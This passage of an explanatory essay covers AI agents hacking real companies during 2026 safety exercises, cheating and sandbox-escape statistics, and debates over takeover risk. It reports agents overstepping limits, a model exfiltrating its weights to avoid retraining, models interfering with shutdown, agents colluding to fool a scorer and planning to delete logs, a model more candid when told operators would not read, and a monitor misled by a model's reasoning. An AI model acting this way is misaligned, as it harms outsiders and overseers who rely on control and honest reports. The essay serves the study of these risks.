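| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget, having tried to give up eight times |

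The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious program to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it, which limited the harm.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic changed its view after further experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that such evidence came from real systems only about 1% of the time.

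The researchers also reran the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without the extra evidence. It abandoned its original route only after a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

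Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but wrongly assumed it had permission because the company's name almost matched the fictional target's. When researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of reruns in which it interacted with the company's system fell from 69% to 23%.

Anthropic called this conduct misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and kept pursuing the task even when they might harm outsiders. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. One experiment makes the finding about concealment a little less reassuring. When researchers interrupted Mythos 5 to ask about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. The figure was 27% when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

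Other companies had similar incidents. Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw in another company's systems after a testing contractor accidentally gave it internet access, as Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the behaviour resembled the earlier incidents and promised a full account. Meta's case reveals much less about the causes of such behaviour than Anthropic's experiments do.

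An incident at OpenAI in July involved coordination and planned concealment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also studied how to alter or delete records of their actions, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task as intended.

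In a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The agents' conduct included creating fake human identities, and Stokel-Walker describes it in the title *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic's finding of no concealment does not cover this test.

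### How often do models break the rules?

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as the four. Serious incidents therefore seem rare, but few of those sessions would have given a model both an impossible task and a way onto the internet. Rates are much higher in tests that deliberately create such conditions.

In one test, Anthropic gave models tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

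The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often, in 62.8%.

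AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But more capable models did not cheat more often, according to CyberScoop, and AISI's researchers suspect that the rates differ because of how companies train their models.

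Anthropic's experiments support this explanation. Some training exercises reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. Anthropic left a set of these out of Mythos 5's final training because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now thinks that was a mistake. A version it trained with a wider range of such exercises reasoned in a less biased way.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This suggests that developers can make such behaviour much rarer, but also that cheating learned in one setting can lead to hacking in another.

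### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Many earlier studies of AI misbehaviour relied on fictional scenarios, and critics doubt that these reveal much about what models would do elsewhere. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at AISI, compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

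The ape researchers had exciting anecdotes. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But the researchers rarely counted how often the apes produced meaningless combinations. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. In one of his longest sequences, Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange.

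Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. In one of its best-known stories, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and falsely told him it was blind so that he would help. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, the models had been told to do so, so the results may show only that they follow instructions.

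Other experiments pressure a model, for instance by telling it to achieve its goal "at all costs", and make an unethical action the obvious way to succeed. In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a model with conflicting instructions may simply waver between them, and that nobody would see a threat to humanity if the conflict were about which of two desserts to recommend.

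They also question whether a model has a stable character that could hold a lasting goal. They compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone after the performance. They argue that a model's conduct in a contrived scenario shows what it can be led to do, but is poor evidence of what it would do in other circumstances. They do not deny that AI might scheme, now or in future.

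*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) applies the complaint about human-like descriptions to the incidents of 2026, calling "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word can also distract from what people did. In Anthropic's four cases, people told Claude to hack, switched off its safeguards and left the internet connected by mistake.

### Do the new incidents answer the sceptics?

Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2026 incidents, because nobody had designed those tests to tempt a model into attacking outsiders, and the systems it entered were real. The actor comparison is also less comforting in these cases, since an AI that is only playing a hacker can still break into a real database. The difference between playing a role and having a lasting goal still matters for predicting behaviour, because a lasting goal would carry over to new situations and a role might not.

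More examples are also available now than in 2025. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, agents both exceeded their instructions and acted deceptively. But a list of failures cannot show how often agents behave well, so it shares some of the weakness of the anecdotes about apes.

Some experiments include the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Anthropic varied the evidence it gave a model and compared how the model behaved. An earlier study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a model will protect its goals. The researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This shows that a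 model can act to avoid a change to its values, but it is weak evidence that models would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers created both the threat and the opportunity.

The 2026 incidents also happened outside ordinary use, during hacking exercises that the models were carrying out without their usual safeguards. Some of the exercises had become impossible. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to attack anything. The company's sandbox tests give some reason for caution. They involved software, data and other technical work unrelated to security, yet Mythos 5 tried to escape in more than half of the runs.

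### When a model suspects a test

Low rates in tests are reassuring only if models behave the same way elsewhere, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, but in a few cases models had noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. Another study found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that being able to sort transcripts does not show that a model knows when it is being tested itself. Anthropic nevertheless warns that more capable models may recognise evaluations and behave better in them.

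A low overall rate of rule-breaking does not rule out a much higher rate in scenarios that a model takes to be real. Suppose a hypothetical model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and follows the rules in all of those. If it breaks the rules in 3% of scenarios overall, it breaks them in 30% of the scenarios it takes to be real.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its surroundings are simulated. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third of runs, but only when they had stated that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test may exaggerate how badly they would behave in the real world. However, Mythos 5 had justified its actions the same way during the real incident, when its surroundings were not simulated.

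That justification can also mislead monitoring systems. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the record of the model's actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

### Does recklessness lead to power-seeking?

The incidents include small examples of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents to seek means that are useful for almost any goal. To finish its exercise, Mythos 5 looked for email accounts, a phone number, cryptocurrency and other people's login details, although nobody had told it to get them. OpenAI's agents found that sharing information, and perhaps hiding what they had done, would help them score well.

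These cases weaken Thorstad's objection that scruples can keep an agent from taking what would be useful to it. The models took what was useful to them in ways that harmed strangers, so training had evidently not given them reliable scruples.

But the models pursued these things to complete an assigned task, and there is no sign that they sought more than the task required. The early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up. When Anthropic reran the research model's incident and let the model abandon the exercise without penalty, it did so every time, soon after its original target disappeared. A reminder of which systems were allowed stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. This behavior looks more like an AI taking a task too far than one hiding a goal of its own. An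 AI preparing Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would also have had good reason not to attract attention by attacking companies over a test exercise.

The lack of a lasting goal is only partly reassuring, because people can supply one. Claude's exercises took about 10 to 34 hours of active work and had a definite end. An agent told to maximise a company's profits for a year would always have a use for more money, computing power and influence. If it were as reckless as Mythos 5 and much more capable, it might seek power on a dangerous scale without having a goal of its own. The incidents therefore support the prediction about capable agents with open-ended assignments more than the idea that today's models already want power. Better training seems to have made recklessness much rarer in Anthropic's newer models, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over outside tests.

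## How likely is it, according to those who have studied it?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity run from well under 1% to near-certainty. The people who give them disagree mainly about how hard it is to align a very capable AI and whether people would correct their mistakes in time. They are also answering different questions, so they disagree somewhat less than their estimates suggest.

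### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to estimate the probability of this scenario. He divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
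|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power over people would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Making such AI safe to use is much harder than making AI that would seek power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
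| 4. Some of the AI in use does seek power, and causes over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

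The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI. Carlsmith's doubts are mostly about premises 3 and 5. He expected full alignment to be very difficult, but thought an AI might only need to behave well in the situations it would actually meet, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults. He gave premise 5 only 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control.

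He treated the figures as tentative. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

By late 2026 the first two premises look close to settled. Companies are spending enormous sums on agents that plan, and these agents already surpass the best people at some kinds of mathematics and programming. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of about 10%, but those other figures should change too. He gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would prompt people to act. The break-ins of summer 2026 were such failures, so the premise now depends on how people respond to them. Carlsmith was not confident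 that warnings would be enough, and pointed to climate change, which governments have discussed since the 1960s.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy". He thinks that people who split a prediction into many steps and multiply the probabilities tend to get too low a result. Carlsmith discusses three ways this underestimate could happen.

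When people estimate the probability of a premise, they may not account for how much they would have learned if the earlier premises had come true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. If alignment is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three happen is 36.5%, because anyone who saw the first step happen would have good reason to think that alignment was hard and to expect the next two.

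People may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, and six at 80% give 26%, so a little caution about each premise greatly lowers the result. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. A company without any strong incentive to build a dangerous AI might still build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such cases.

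To check for these biases, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he already had the longer version in mind. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report's reasoning but called 5% "much too low".

The premises may also assume too much, because a short argument can leave steps unstated. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same material but separately lists situational awareness, which is an AI's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. Premise 4 also depends on the inference, which Thorstad disputes, that an AI would pursue power because power would be useful to it. Carlsmith himself had similar doubts. The scenario struck him as "a very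 specific way things could go", and predictions like that usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were his friends and colleagues, who were unusually worried about AI.

Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one takes the earlier premises into account. The objections are reasons to distrust the probabilities themselves. Since some objections suggest the estimate is too high and others that it is too low, they justify a wide range more than a higher or lower estimate.

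### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares reject most of the uncertainty in Carlsmith's table. Sable's story is only part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the argument around it is roughly as follows.

1. Developers grow an AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the AI performs better, and nobody understands how those numbers produce its behaviour.
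2. Training an AI to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it act as though it wants things, because succeeding requires persistence and finding ways around obstacles.
3. It will not want what its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception and sweeteners without calories. The goals that come out of training are just as hard to predict.
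4. Very few of these goals would be best achieved by keeping people alive, healthy and free. An AI pursuing almost any other goal would have better uses for the resources people need, and a reason to stop people from building a rival AI.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
6. Developers would get only one real attempt. They can test an AI while it is too weak to take over, but they need it to behave well once it is strong enough, and nobody would survive to learn from a failure. Engineers still lose space probes and nuclear reactors in fields that they understand far better.

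They expect everyone to die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. They don't claim that somebody certainly will build one, and they want an international treaty to prevent it.

The comparison with evolution has drawn the most criticism. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that developers have much finer control over an AI than evolution had over humans, since they can choose its training data, adjust every number inside it and test it as often as they like. In his review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly objected that nobody was checking whether early humans were developing the wrong goals, or could have retrained them if they were. The evidence from 2026 partly supports these critics, since changes in training seem to have greatly reduced Claude's attempts to escape from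 sandboxes. However, developers still can't read an AI's goals reliably, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the claim about a single attempt relies on a sudden leap in ability that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. If AI improves gradually, the last system too weak to take over will closely resemble the first one strong enough, so most of what developers learned from it should still apply. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even with gradual improvement, some AI must be the first able to take over, and its situation will be new in the one respect that matters. This reply shows that some risk would remain after any amount of testing, but not that the risk would be close to 100%.

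In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised another objection. He said the argument assumes, without saying so, that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas real models have a complicated mixture of tendencies. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the adolescence of technology* replied that this was "a carefully argued conclusion", not an assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for it, but their reasons are mostly about what an ideally effective agent would be like, and today's models are trained to imitate people as well as to succeed at tasks.

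Christiano has argued that even an AI with the wrong goals might keep people alive if it had a slight preference for human survival, because if it controlled a whole planet or more, doing so would take only a small share of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the preference would have to be for the right thing, since an AI that liked something about people might prefer to replace them with something it liked more. That is possible, but each of these disputes leaves a way for disaster to be avoided. Their book makes a strong case that building a superintelligence with today's understanding would be reckless, but its argument that doing so would almost certainly kill everyone is much weaker.

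### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Three of the best-known computer scientists to warn about AI give different reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He had come to think that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones because they can share what they learn more efficiently. A thousand copies of a model can each study different material, then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their internal numbers. People have to teach one another in sentences, which convey much less. Hinton also makes the argument from instrumental convergence.

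He also says he knows of hardly any case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, except a baby controlling its mother, and he has suggested giving AI something like a mother's concern for her child. The comparison does not show that control is impossible, since nobody has tried before to build a mind that a less intelligent being could control. His point about copying is stronger, because it describes something AI companies already do. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10–20%.

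Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, worries most about how companies train agents. If training teaches an AI to seek reward, its surest way to get the most reward is to take over the mechanism that provides it. It would then have to stop people from taking the mechanism back. OpenAI's agents did something like the first step when they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool their scorer. But Turner's objection still applies, because an AI trained with rewards need not end up wanting reward. In a 2023 interview Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, but he thinks even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He founded an organisation, LawZero, to develop a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world.

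Engineers have traditionally built AI by giving a machine an objective and having it find the best way to achieve it. The objective can be badly stated, as King Midas's was when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and his food did too. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that a more capable machine makes such mistakes worse because it pursues the badly stated objective more effectively. His remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what humans want, an idea he and his colleagues studied in the off-switch game. He also thinks developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, as the operator of a nuclear power station must, rather than leaving critics to prove that they are dangerous.

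### The warnings of September 2026

For years most of these warnings came from outside the leading companies or from people who had left them, but in September 2026 people still working there began to give similar warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

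Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc notes that the estimate was one person's judgement and not a measurement, but it is still high by the standard that Russell proposes. A 10% chance in a decade is about 1% a year. For a nuclear reactor, US regulators aim for less than a 0.01% chance a year of serious damage to the core, a far smaller disaster.

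Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

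Amodei's warning is narrower than Hubinger's. Damage on that scale would not reach even the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, although Amodei expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. His warning is also easier to check, because the period he named runs from March to September 2027.

He proposed three steps.

1. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
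2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

He described several levels of agreement for the last step, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

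Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show such behaviour, so he thought even one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to prefer a delay now to one in 2023, but only if alignment research can make use of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that a year or two is nearly enough.

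Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). He had already told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other companies (The News International, *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?*, 2026). He called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted an exemption from US antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate, but Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, or for new legislation, before working on safety. The next day he added that pacing would have downsides but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026), though he did not commit OpenAI to any particular speed.

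Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

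Anonymous sources may have seen evidence that isn't available to outsiders, but nobody can tell how representative they are. Alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

### Do company leaders warn out of self-interest?

Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Quartz had described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". The suspicion is reasonable, because strict rules can be easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor, and a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises its capabilities. Anthropic published the essay's proposals while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

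The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief called for the US to stop selling the most advanced chips to China and to let the government block unsafe models. Both measures could hold back Anthropic's competitors, though the second could also hold back Anthropic. Giving outsiders free access to its offices has less obvious commercial value, because they might report something embarrassing.

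Self-interest is also a poor explanation for warnings from people who lose by giving them. Coxon gave up his career in the industry. Hinton had left Google before he spoke out, and Bengio and Russell are academics. Company leaders have at least as strong a motive to play down the danger, and several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. A leader's motives are a good reason to give less weight to an unsupported assurance or warning, but they have no bearing on evidence that others can check, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

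### AI as normal technology

Some AI researchers do not think superintelligence is the right thing to worry about. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as a tool they can control rather than as a separate species. They did not mean that AI is unimportant.

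Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what AI can do and how it changes the world. New methods first have to become useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Safety concerns slow the process further where mistakes are serious, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which an AI gains only if people or circumstances give it. They expected companies to have good commercial reasons not to put unreliable systems in charge of anything important. On this view, a disaster would require many organisations to hand over control to an AI before it had been shown to be trustworthy in less important work.

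They prefer to keep people safe with defences around the model, such as monitoring, restricted access and better computer security, rather than rely on alignment. A model can't always identify a harmful request, since an email that looks like ordinary marketing may be part of a fraud. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find because the two start from such different assumptions about how the world works.

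Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position after a year of rapid progress. They chart views about AI on two axes, which are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. They think many AI company leaders take only the potential seriously. Kapoor and his colleagues take both seriously, and want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, with alignment as one defence among several. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, repeats their example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but clinical trials will still take years unless people redesign them.

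Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the alarm over "rogue synthetic minds" and the promises of utopia both depend on misleading metaphors, and that these metaphors direct lawmakers' attention to the wrong problems.

The argument about obstacles is persuasive for hospitals, factories and law, and it is a serious objection to the timetable in *AI 2027*. It is less persuasive for the AI companies themselves, which need no regulator's approval to use a new model in their own research. The expectation that companies would hold back unreliable systems also looks weaker after the break-ins of summer 2026. But those failures were containable, and companies and outside investigators studied them and changed their practices, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn to manage AI. A failure that people could not contain would seriously undermine their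 view, but by then it would be too late to revise it.

### What surveys have found

Surveys also include people who don't write books and essays about the risk. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those it contacted. It randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

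| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | The same, because people are unable to control AI | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
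| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |

The 10% in the third row is inconsistent with the 5% in the first, because a disaster caused by people failing to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI. Naming a specific cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine. Such a large difference from wording alone suggests that most researchers had no firm estimate.

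Months of debate in the tournament hardly brought the superforecasters and the specialists closer together. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that may not help with an event that has never happened. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. The institute later compared participants' accuracy on such questions with their estimates of extinction and found no clear link, so the early results do not show whose estimates of extinction to trust.

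Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their reasons as well as their opinions. It found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may convince people, or people who are already worried may seek them out. All of these surveys came before the incidents and the rapid progress of 2026.

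### Why averaging the figures would mislead

Averaging these estimates would not settle the disagreement, because they are estimates of different things. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within ten years, and Carlsmith's is for disempowerment by 2070. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. Someone who thought a superintelligence had a 20% chance of being built within ten years, and a 95% chance of killing everyone if it were built, would put the chance of it killing everyone in those ten years at about 19%.

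Even one person's estimate of the risk depends on which outcome is meant. In 2023 Christiano gave an 11% chance that an AI takeover would kill most people, a 22% chance of a takeover of any kind, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these as his estimate of the risk.

The estimates are also not independent, because many of the people who make them have read the same books and talked to one another. Hinton has said that he would put the risk above 50% on his own judgement, but that he gives a lower figure because people he respects are less worried. An average that included his figure and theirs would count their opinions twice.

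The combined estimate also depends on the method of averaging. For example, the figures 0.38%, 5%, 10% and 95% roughly represent superforecasters, Carlsmith's first estimate, Hubinger and near-certainty. Their mean is about 28% and their median is 7.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, as some forecasters prefer, gives about 13%. There is no neutral rule for choosing among these methods, and nobody who holds one of the four views would accept the result as a fair statement of the evidence.

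Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on such figures. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has either kind of basis for a probability of extinction from AI. They are right that the numbers are a poor basis for fine calculations, such as whether a policy is worth its exact cost. But governments must still judge the risk without them, because a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were small.

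The probability of losing control also depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks that careful training, inspection and a willingness to hold models back could make the risk very small, and he still opposes a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Both can be right, since choices clearly affect the risk, but how far they could reduce it depends on whether anyone can align a superintelligence. Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company has no plan for that yet.

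## What did Musk and Zuckerberg disagree about at first?

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg began arguing about AI in 2014, long before AI could do much of its own research or break into other companies' computers. Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, feared a superintelligence would escape human control and wanted governments to act early. Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook (now Meta), thought such fears were premature and might delay AI that would save lives. Musk was mostly talking about superintelligence and Zuckerberg about these life-saving systems, so neither answered much of the other's case.

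### Musk's early warnings

In the summer of 2014 Musk told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them rather than to make money, which worried the columnist Dowd (2014, *Silicon Valley Sharknado*). In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. The comparison is a warning about overconfidence, but it doesn't explain why an AI would turn on its makers, which Bostrom had tried to do in his book. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reports that Musk also called for international regulation.

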